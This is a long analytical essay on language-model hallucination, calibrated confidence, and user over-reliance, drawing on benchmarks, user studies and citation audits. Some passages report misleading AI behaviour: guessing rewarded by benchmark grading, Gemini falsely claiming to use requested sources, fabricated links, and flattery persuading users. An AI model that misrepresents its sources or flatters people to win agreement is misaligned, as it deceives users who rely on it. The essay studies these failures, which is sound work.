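Declining may be worth more than 0 if the model also suggests where to look. If a pointer to the Nobel committee's website is worth half as much as a right answer, the threshold for *k* = 1 rises from 50 to 75 percent. In general, if declining is worth *a* points, the threshold is (*k* + *a*)/(1 + *k*). A model should therefore guess less often about things the user can easily look up.

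The rule gives bad results if the percentages are wrong. When *k* is 4, the threshold is 80 percent, so the model that was right on only 70 of the 100 answers it marked 90 percent will give all of them. The user will end up with 70 − (30 × 4) = −50 points, which is worse than getting no answers. Good calibration isn't enough either. The model that attaches 80 percent to everything will answer every question if the threshold is 75 percent and none if it is 90, so the user can't get a more careful selection of answers by changing *k*.

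A model could also give a confidence percentage with every answer and let the user apply her own threshold. That gives her more information than declining to answer, but it works only if she reads the percentage and takes it seriously.

### Why models guess

In September 2025, Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, published an explanation of why models so often guess when they could decline. They prove that a model that learns to imitate text, as models do in the first stage of training, will make some errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Roughly, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the error rate it would have at sorting. No pattern predicts people's birthdays, so a model can't sort true birthdays from false ones when the text didn't cover them. If 20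 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

This result applies only to the first stage. The researchers deny that such errors are inevitable, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. They argue that errors survive later training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the notation above, *k* is 0, and so is the threshold. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. So if two models know equally much, the one that always guesses will rank higher.

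A review of ten influential tests found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing made-up facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
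|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*k* per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*k*, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when *k* is above about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. At *k* = 1, both models score below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

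This account of incentives is convincing, but the researchers didn't check it experimentally by training one model on ordinary tests and another on tests with penalties, then comparing how much they guessed. Hu and colleagues cite some supporting evidence that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards makes calibration worse. They also note that training a model to reply "I don't know" can lead it to withhold things it does know, a problem that better grading alone may not solve.

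### The latest models

Some tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to setting *k* at 1. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, although the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

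Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and net scores, and subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The last column shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one. Claude Fable 5.2's scores come from the newer, harder version of the test.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
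| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers have become much rarer, mostly because the models can answer more questions correctly. But when Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

Other models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest figure in the last column, 4 percent. A low figure isn't impressive by itself, since a model that declined every question would get 0. The next lowest figure is 8 percent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

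Which kind of model is better depends on *k*. Suppose a cautious model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines the rest. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong, beats it by 67 points to 48 when *k* is 1. The two tie when *k* is 2.9. When *k* is 9, the cautious model scores 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores −29.

Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when neither could look anything up. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

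These results come from tests with a single penalty for errors, so they don't show whether a model would guess less if a user told it that errors were heavily penalized. Kalai and his co-authors suggest testing this by stating the confidence threshold in the question and repeating the test with different thresholds. At a threshold of 90 percent, a model that follows the instruction should be right on at least nine in ten of the questions it still answers. The nurse would learn from this test whether she can get Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge without so many of its guesses.

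## Do people trust answers as much as they should?

Even when a model signals its doubts, users may not respond to them. Their reliance is poorly calibrated when they accept a wrong answer (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance).

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
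|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 14 (over-reliance) | 90 |
| User rejects | 4 (under-reliance) | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A user who accepts 90 percent of the answers from a model that is right 80 percent of the time looks only slightly too trusting on average. But she may still accept 70 percent of the errors. In that case, 84 percent of the answers she accepts are right, barely better than the 80 percent she would get by accepting everything. The average can hide this problem even when the acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy exactly. Someone who accepted 80 of 100 answers at random would typically accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

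*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that average accuracy can hide over-reliance. People judged whether AI-generated answers were right, using one of three kinds of supporting information. 70 percent of the answers were right. Overall accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but the people whose supporting information came from a language model were much worse at spotting the wrong answers, so they must have accepted more of the right ones. To detect this, researchers have to know which answers were wrong and look at those separately, which they can't do with a survey of how much people trust chatbots.

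### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Researchers can measure a reader's confidence in an answer as they measure a model's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the readers did not see.

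In the first experiment, the models wrote their explanations without instructions about how sure to sound. The table compares the models' confidence with the readers', using calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUC). The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
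|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' token probabilities were higher for the right answer at least 75 percent of the time. So the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the readers.

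Readers were also overconfident in the models, particularly on the academic questions. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85 percent of a larger set of trivia questions but only 63 percent of those in the experiment, and readers couldn't have known that they had a harder selection. But this selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't reliably better at this.

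Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The second experiment compared long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. Steyvers and his co-authors suspect that training models on people's preferences makes the problem worse, because people tend to prefer longer answers.

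### Matching the wording to the confidence

Readers were least confident in an answer when it began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". In the second experiment, the researchers assigned these openings without regard to the model's actual confidence. To simulate a model that hedged according to its confidence, they kept only the ratings in which the opening matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched if the model's confidence was at most 65 percent, and "sure" matched if it was above 75 percent.

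This narrowed both gaps considerably (last column of the table). The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, which makes the figures look slightly better than they should. But for GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged across all the cut-offs they tried was still about 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change how accurate readers' own answers were, though. On the academic questions, readers chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Better wording didn't help because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell readers which answer is right. That knowledge is more useful to someone who can look the matter up or ask a colleague.

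These three models are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes. But these results can't show whether current explanations give readers better clues to the mistakes that remain.

### What people take "confident" to mean

A service could also show the model's confidence in a label next to the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such labels in *When Should I Trust This?*, using 8 interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, and an experiment with 5,151 more. They did much of the work at Meta, which runs its own chatbot.

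All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage would mean. Some took "85 percent" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage would mislead the person who thought it meant she could skip checking.

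In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. In one, the chatbot told the user to water the plant every day, and in another it gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most people also saw an indicator, which could be a label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again.

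The indicators made only small differences to first impressions. Plain confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, although people in the interviews had mostly preferred percentages. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. Telling people that the chatbot was confident therefore affected their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small.

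The differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is only weak evidence against the indicators, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong has little use for an estimate of how likely it was to be right. In ordinary use, nobody reveals the correct answer a minute later, so people act on their first impressions. The experiment paired high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so it couldn't test whether an accurate indicator would help people reject errors, but it does suggest that many people would pay little attention to one.

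After the reveal, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by only about 0.5 if it was right. Warren and colleagues also found that confident wrong answers damaged trust more than overly cautious right ones, so they suggest that developers err on the side of caution. That is reasonable for protecting a chatbot's reputation, but a model that understates its confidence everywhere also misleads users about how reliable its answers are, and may teach them to ignore its warnings.

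### The same hedge in different languages

Readers of different languages may also interpret hedges differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared models' internal confidence, the confidence they state, and the confidence people perceive in their wording. To measure perceived confidence, they showed native speakers of seven languages 80 AI-written answers per language, ranging from very unsure to very sure. For each answer, the speakers gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to assign.

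On average, Italian speakers' ranges ran from 47 to 69 percent, English speakers' from 39 to 61, and Japanese speakers' from 34 to 60. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence than most others in the answers meant to sound least confident, and Japanese speakers perceived less in those meant to sound most confident. If this pattern holds, a warning that works on English speakers may not work on Italian speakers.

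People who shared a language also disagreed. English speakers split into two groups over "I guess d", and some Japanese speakers disagreed about whether an answer with two hedges meant almost no confidence or a moderate amount. Each reader's range was typically more than 20 points wide, so the wording doesn't correspond to one number even for a single person.

The comparison between languages needs some caution because only 7 to 10 people rated each one. In addition, GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in each language, and its "low confidence" phrases may have been stronger in Italian than in English. If so, the Italian readers may have read them correctly. But a user who reads an Italian answer has the same problem whether it comes from her reading or the model's writing. Terranova and colleagues also found that models' confidence was generally better calibrated in English than in the other languages,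 so speakers of those languages may have both poorer signals and less agreement about how to read them.

### A friendly manner

People respond to an answer's conversational style as well as its confidence. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one of several prepared questions, and it replied with false information in a more or less conversational style. One example, reported in McVerry's (2026) *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a news article from Sundar's university, Penn State, was the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found such claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

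The researchers explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition and judgement. A conversational reply makes that assumption less likely to come to mind. The assumption may be crude, but in this experiment it would have given people a reason to doubt the claim about ginger.

Some participants could also verify the answer. One group saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, another had to click a button to check it before going on, and a third could click if they wanted to. The answer's credibility fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone didn't help. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so it was useful to include a group that had to.

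However, all the chatbot's health claims were false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people distrust everything would have done equally well. An experiment also has to include correct answers to show whether people are judging better or just becoming more suspicious.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, included both. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a GPT-4.1-based chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Some people got a warm version that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm and neutral versions gave the same facts in response to each question. Participants could search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

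When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers describe the first result as warmth making people over-rely on the chatbot, but the most likely explanation is that warmth made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong. Warmth would then help a user whose chatbot is usually right and harm one whose chatbot is often wrong, without making either of them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

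Similarly, participants who trusted chatbots more did better on questions where the chatbot was right and worse on questions where it was wrong. Across all the questions, the two effects cancelled out, so trust seemed to make no difference.

### Who checks, and when

In the survey by Warren and her co-authors, 95 percent of users said that they verified some, but not all, of a chatbot's answers. Selective checking makes sense, since nobody has time to check everything, but it works only if people pick out the answers that need checking. In a study of 199 participants by Yazan and his co-authors, whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Checking depended much more on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none, and those who trusted chatbots less checked more.

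Participants visited websites more often for questions they thought were too hard for the chatbot. But they were poor judges of difficulty, and believing a question was hard made them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Checking didn't always help, either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who consulted another AI source did slightly better. This may be largely because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, unlike in Earp's case, where a quick search would have been enough. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, and the wrong one was a kind of mosquito, which kills enormous numbers of people, though no single mosquito does.

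### Learning from experience

Regular users might learn over time how much to trust a chatbot, even if they misjudge individual answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on topics such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation was used to measure how much participants had come to rely on it.

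Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly, relying on the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and on the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, people did not learn over four conversations to trust an assistant that was always right more than one that was always wrong. The one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 percent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

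The participants had little knowledge to check the assistant's answers against. In a trial run, students got only 47 percent of the questions right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People asking about a familiar subject would probably notice more, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject.

Even good feedback teaches people about the source as a whole, but a user also needs to know whether a particular answer is right. In the first experiment, an assistant that had answered four questions in a row correctly could still persuade people to accept a false answer to the fifth. A good record makes people trust the assistant more, which makes its next error more persuasive. This drawback is unavoidable when people rely on track records, and it is small if errors are rare, but it is another reason to keep separate records for different kinds of question.

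People relied on AI assistants 83 percent of the time and on human advisers 65 percent of the time in an experiment that gave feedback on both. Of the strategies the researchers examined, flattering the participant was most associated with success.

### Can users monitor a model?

The people in these conversations started with a high level of trust and lowered it when they learned of errors, which is much what anti-reductionists say hearers are allowed to do. Many users would probably say they do the same. Respondents to Warren's survey were asked whether they assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise, and their average answer was almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

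But Goldberg and Henderson say a hearer may trust by default only if she would respond to signs of trouble. Participants without feedback mostly don't meet this condition, since they would have believed the unhelpful assistant about as readily as the helpful one. They resemble Goldberg's Polyanna, who would believe anyone. If that makes her true beliefs unjustified, then many of the true beliefs people get from chatbots are unjustified too.

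*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) lists what people can consider when they monitor one another: who the speaker is, what she stands to gain, the reputation she risks, how often she has been right, and who made the claim first. It argues that a language model gives this kind of vigilance nothing real to work on. This is slightly overstated, because a model does have a track record, even if few users have seen it. But the answer doesn't show that record, so users judge the answer by its tone and style instead. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a chatbot's cooperative tone may itself make people less vigilant, which fits the results on warmth and conversational style.

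The way a person answers is some evidence of what they know. Someone who can explain a subject at length has usually studied it, and someone who sounds sure risks embarrassment if she is wrong. But a developer can change the length, warmth and apparent certainty of a model's answers with a line of instructions, without making them any more accurate. Steyvers, Yazan and their co-authors did this in their experiments, and people's trust changed anyway. Fricker's point that a speaker's manner rarely reveals honest error applies even more to models, because their manner is so easy to adjust.

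People also seem to get worse at checking answers when they need to check them more. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) observed that as tasks became denser, people evaluating a model's answers relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass.

This may lend some support to Herbert, who doubts that monitoring is worth requiring at all. Suppose the user from the first table keeps the same habits with a better model, which gets 960 of 1,000 questions right. She still rejects 5 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, so she gives up 48 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. With the original model, she gave up 4 right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones. Rejecting answers is now worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. As models improve, a poor judge of answers will often do better to accept them all, unless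 errors are very harmful or she can check the answers she doubts instead of rejecting them.

That advice is sound for a pub quiz, but the nurse needs something better than blind trust or a feeling about each answer. She could measure how reliable the model is on dosing questions in general by checking a sample of doses against a reliable reference and counting the errors. This is closer to Fricker's local reductionism than to trust by default, since it gives her evidence about what the model is good at. If the model gets one dose in ten wrong, 20 random checks have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one error. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, even 100 checks will find no errors more than a third of the time. For errors that rare, she has to rely on someone who has tested the model on thousands of questions.

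## Do sources and citations give the user real evidence?

If a model cites a source for a dose, the nurse can check that answer even if she knows nothing about the model's record. This is especially useful if chatbots can't vouch for what they say, as several philosophers think, because she can rely on the source instead. She will usually still be relying on testimony, but a drug reference book has named editors and a reputation she can look into.

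A citation does this job only if five things are true:

1. The source exists.
2. The model read it.
3. The source supports the claim.
4. The source is itself reliable.
5. The user opens it.

The second matters least to the user. A page that supports the claim is good evidence even if the model found it after writing the answer. But a model that hasn't read a page is much less likely to describe it correctly.

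### One answer, step by step

In June 2025, staff at Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's sources. Gemini replied that he allegedly had, according to a Radio France segment. It quoted a crude joke from the segment and gave one link. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, describes the case.

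The link worked, but it led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer. The Radio France segment does exist, and Gemini had probably drawn on some version of its text, because the quotation is close to the transcript, with a few words added. The segment more or less supports what Gemini attributed to it. But it was satire, so it was a poor source for a serious question, and Gemini didn't mention that it was satirical.

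Gemini's answer also included the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeal to extremist groups, attributed to a Wikipedia page but without a link. The Wikipedia page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and cites a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A user who opened Gemini's one link would have noticed that something was wrong, but she would have had to find the segment herself and recognise it as comedy to understand the problem.

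### Does the source exist, and did the model read it?

Researchers can check whether a source exists by trying the link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links cited by ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, between 5 and 18 percent of links were dead, and between 3 and 13 percent of all links were dead and had no archived copy. The pages in this second group probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones.

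Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight ordinary search models. The agents' higher rate comes mostly from Google's, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and invented 13.3 percent of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models.

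A working link to the wrong page is harder to notice than an invented link, and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found many such links in early 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies.

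People rarely use a chatbot this way. They usually ask a question, and the tool starts from pages it has found, which should make it easier to cite the right one. So the 60 percent isn't an error rate for ordinary citations. But some of the tools clearly attached links to text without tracing where it came from.

Whether a model has read a page is the hardest thing to check from outside. Rao and colleagues found one good clue in dead links. A search engine's index is always slightly out of date, so a model that takes its links from real searches will sometimes cite a page that has since disappeared. But four of OpenAI's search models produced roughly 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. This suggests that the models made up addresses instead of copying them from search results, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

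A chatbot that can search may still answer without searching, which may be what happened to Earp. A later CJR article argues that if a company advertises live search and its chatbot doesn't use it for a simple question about current events, that is a product defect, not something users should have to anticipate.

### Does the source support the claim?

The EBU and BBC study mostly concerns this step. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers, partly on whether the cited source supported the claims. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent, which includes answers with no sources. For example, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer about China's exports, but neither of its two sources contained many of the figures.

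Gemini had these problems in 72 percent of its answers and accounted for more than half of all the answers that had them. The rate was 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for both Copilot and Perplexity. The journalists may have been strict because they were judging how chatbots handled their own employers' work, but they were also well placed to notice when an answer misreported it.

The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of its answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 percent in that round to 37 percent in the next. Gizmodo reports that Copilot improved most on sourcing and Gemini didn't improve. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service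 media* (July 2026) still gives the 2025 figures, so there has probably been no later round.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automates the check for medicine. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers, splits them into single statements and has another model judge whether the cited sources support each one. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the judging model agreed with a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. Depending on the model, between about 50 and 90 percent of answers contained something that their sources didn't support. Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. The share of faulty answers is higher than the share of faulty statements because a single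 unsupported statement makes the whole answer count as faulty.

The audit that separates these steps best is from May 2026. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it backed up the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

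| | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The paper's label for the last column, "factual accuracy", is misleading because a true claim with a badly chosen link fails the test. The figures therefore don't mean that half of what GPT-5.4 wrote was false. The scoring is also strict. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. Another language model graded the claims, and uncertain cases counted as failures. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, may do better.

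Even so, the gap between the columns is too wide for strict scoring to explain all of it, and it matters for how people check citations. Suppose a user opens one of GPT-5.4's links, sees that the page is about the right subject and closes it. Before she looked, the page had a 48 percent chance of supporting the claim. If every page that supports a claim is also on topic, the chance is now 48 out of 94, or about 51 percent. She probably feels reassured, but she has learned almost nothing about whether the page supports the claim. To check that, she has to find the sentence that backs it up.

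Onweller and colleagues also limited two models to different numbers of searches and other tool calls, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of claims that were supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic. The researchers suspect that models with more material mix up which fact came from which page. If so, citations are least trustworthy in the reports that look most thorough. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a paper from August 2026, examines where in a deep research system such mistakes arise.

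### Is the source any good?

A citation can be accurate and still be poor evidence. Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland when asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president. A Belgian journalist in the EBU and BBC study objected that these pages leave out the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay so long. In an answer about Tesla, Perplexity presented material from a satirical column as fact. Both answers could pass a test that only checks claims against their sources.

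Analysts at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that the assistants "treat all sources as equally reliable" and place blogs and social media posts beside established news organisations without marking the difference. When asked about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the army's secret service had named as a source of Russian disinformation. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58 percent were Wikipedia pages.

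Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern while counting dead links. On questions written by experts in 32 academic and professional fields, 18 percent of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, compared with under 1 percent for the two other models. Reddit is a good source for owners' complaints about a washing machine, but a doubtful one for most expert questions. The models also cited academic work. Between 7 and 17 percent of their links went to sites that block automated visitors, mostly academic publishers.

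Models can cite only what they can find, and much of the best material is behind paywalls or on sites that block them, so these counts don't show that models prefer bad sources. The EBU and BBC point out that Canadian news organisations, including Radio-Canada's parent company, are suing OpenAI, which may help explain the many citations to Wikipedia. Whatever the cause, the user gets a weaker source and isn't told that a better one exists.

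NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got a more encouraging result in August 2026, when they tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot recognized the false premise. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots also debunked most of the other falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

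So chatbots can reject a false story, at least when it is well known and other outlets have already refuted it. That is easier than ranking two respectable-looking sources that disagree. None of these audits shows whether a model gives a peer-reviewed study more weight than a confident web page. A researcher could test this by giving a model one of each with opposite conclusions, then swapping the labels without changing the text. A model that weighs the kind of source should then change its answer, while one that sides with the more confident wording both times is judging by style.

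### Asking for reputable sources

Telling the model to use good sources, as some of the Reddit users with custom instructions did, may not avoid this problem. Things still went wrong in the EBU and BBC study, although nearly all its questions began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

Gemini often claimed to use the requested sources without doing so. It introduced one answer as "drawn from NPR sources" and then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. Journalists found incorrect or uncheckable claims about sourcing in 54 percent of Gemini's answers, but in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The unused pages included a report on first-class train seats and a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

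Assistants also wrongly told several broadcasters that they had published nothing on a subject. In one answer, Perplexity found no report on a Georgian broadcaster's website of a salute by Musk, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one.

The study didn't include the same questions without the request, so it can't show that the request caused these faults. Naming one outlet is also a narrower request than asking for reputable sources. But the Gemini answers show that a phrase like "according to the BBC" is no evidence that the model used the BBC. A user who wants only certain sources is better off using a setting that restricts the search itself, if one exists, and checking the web addresses rather than the wording.

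### What a citation does for a reader who doesn't open it

Most readers never look at the sources an answer cites. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The researchers, not the model, chose the citations by running a Google search on each answer and attaching the top results. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, they instead attached random links from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and the web address only showed when participants hovered over it.

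Citations raised people's trust ratings only a little. Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could be chance, and even the larger gain over no citations is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Source icons also made only a small difference in the experiment with the snake plant and the blood-pressure drug.

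After adjusting for factors such as age and politics, Ding and colleagues estimate that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but that 0.27 points of this were lost if the citation was random. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, which goes a bit further than their data support. The net gain from random citations is about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance, especially since the analysis treats ten ratings by one person as if ten people had given them. The 0.27-point penalty is also hard to explain, because random and relevant citations looked the same to anyone who didn't check them.

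The experiment does show, worryingly, that attaching irrelevant links didn't measurably reduce trust in the chatbot compared with citing nothing. People checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10 percent, and a check meant moving the mouse, not reading the page. Those who checked a random link didn't trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

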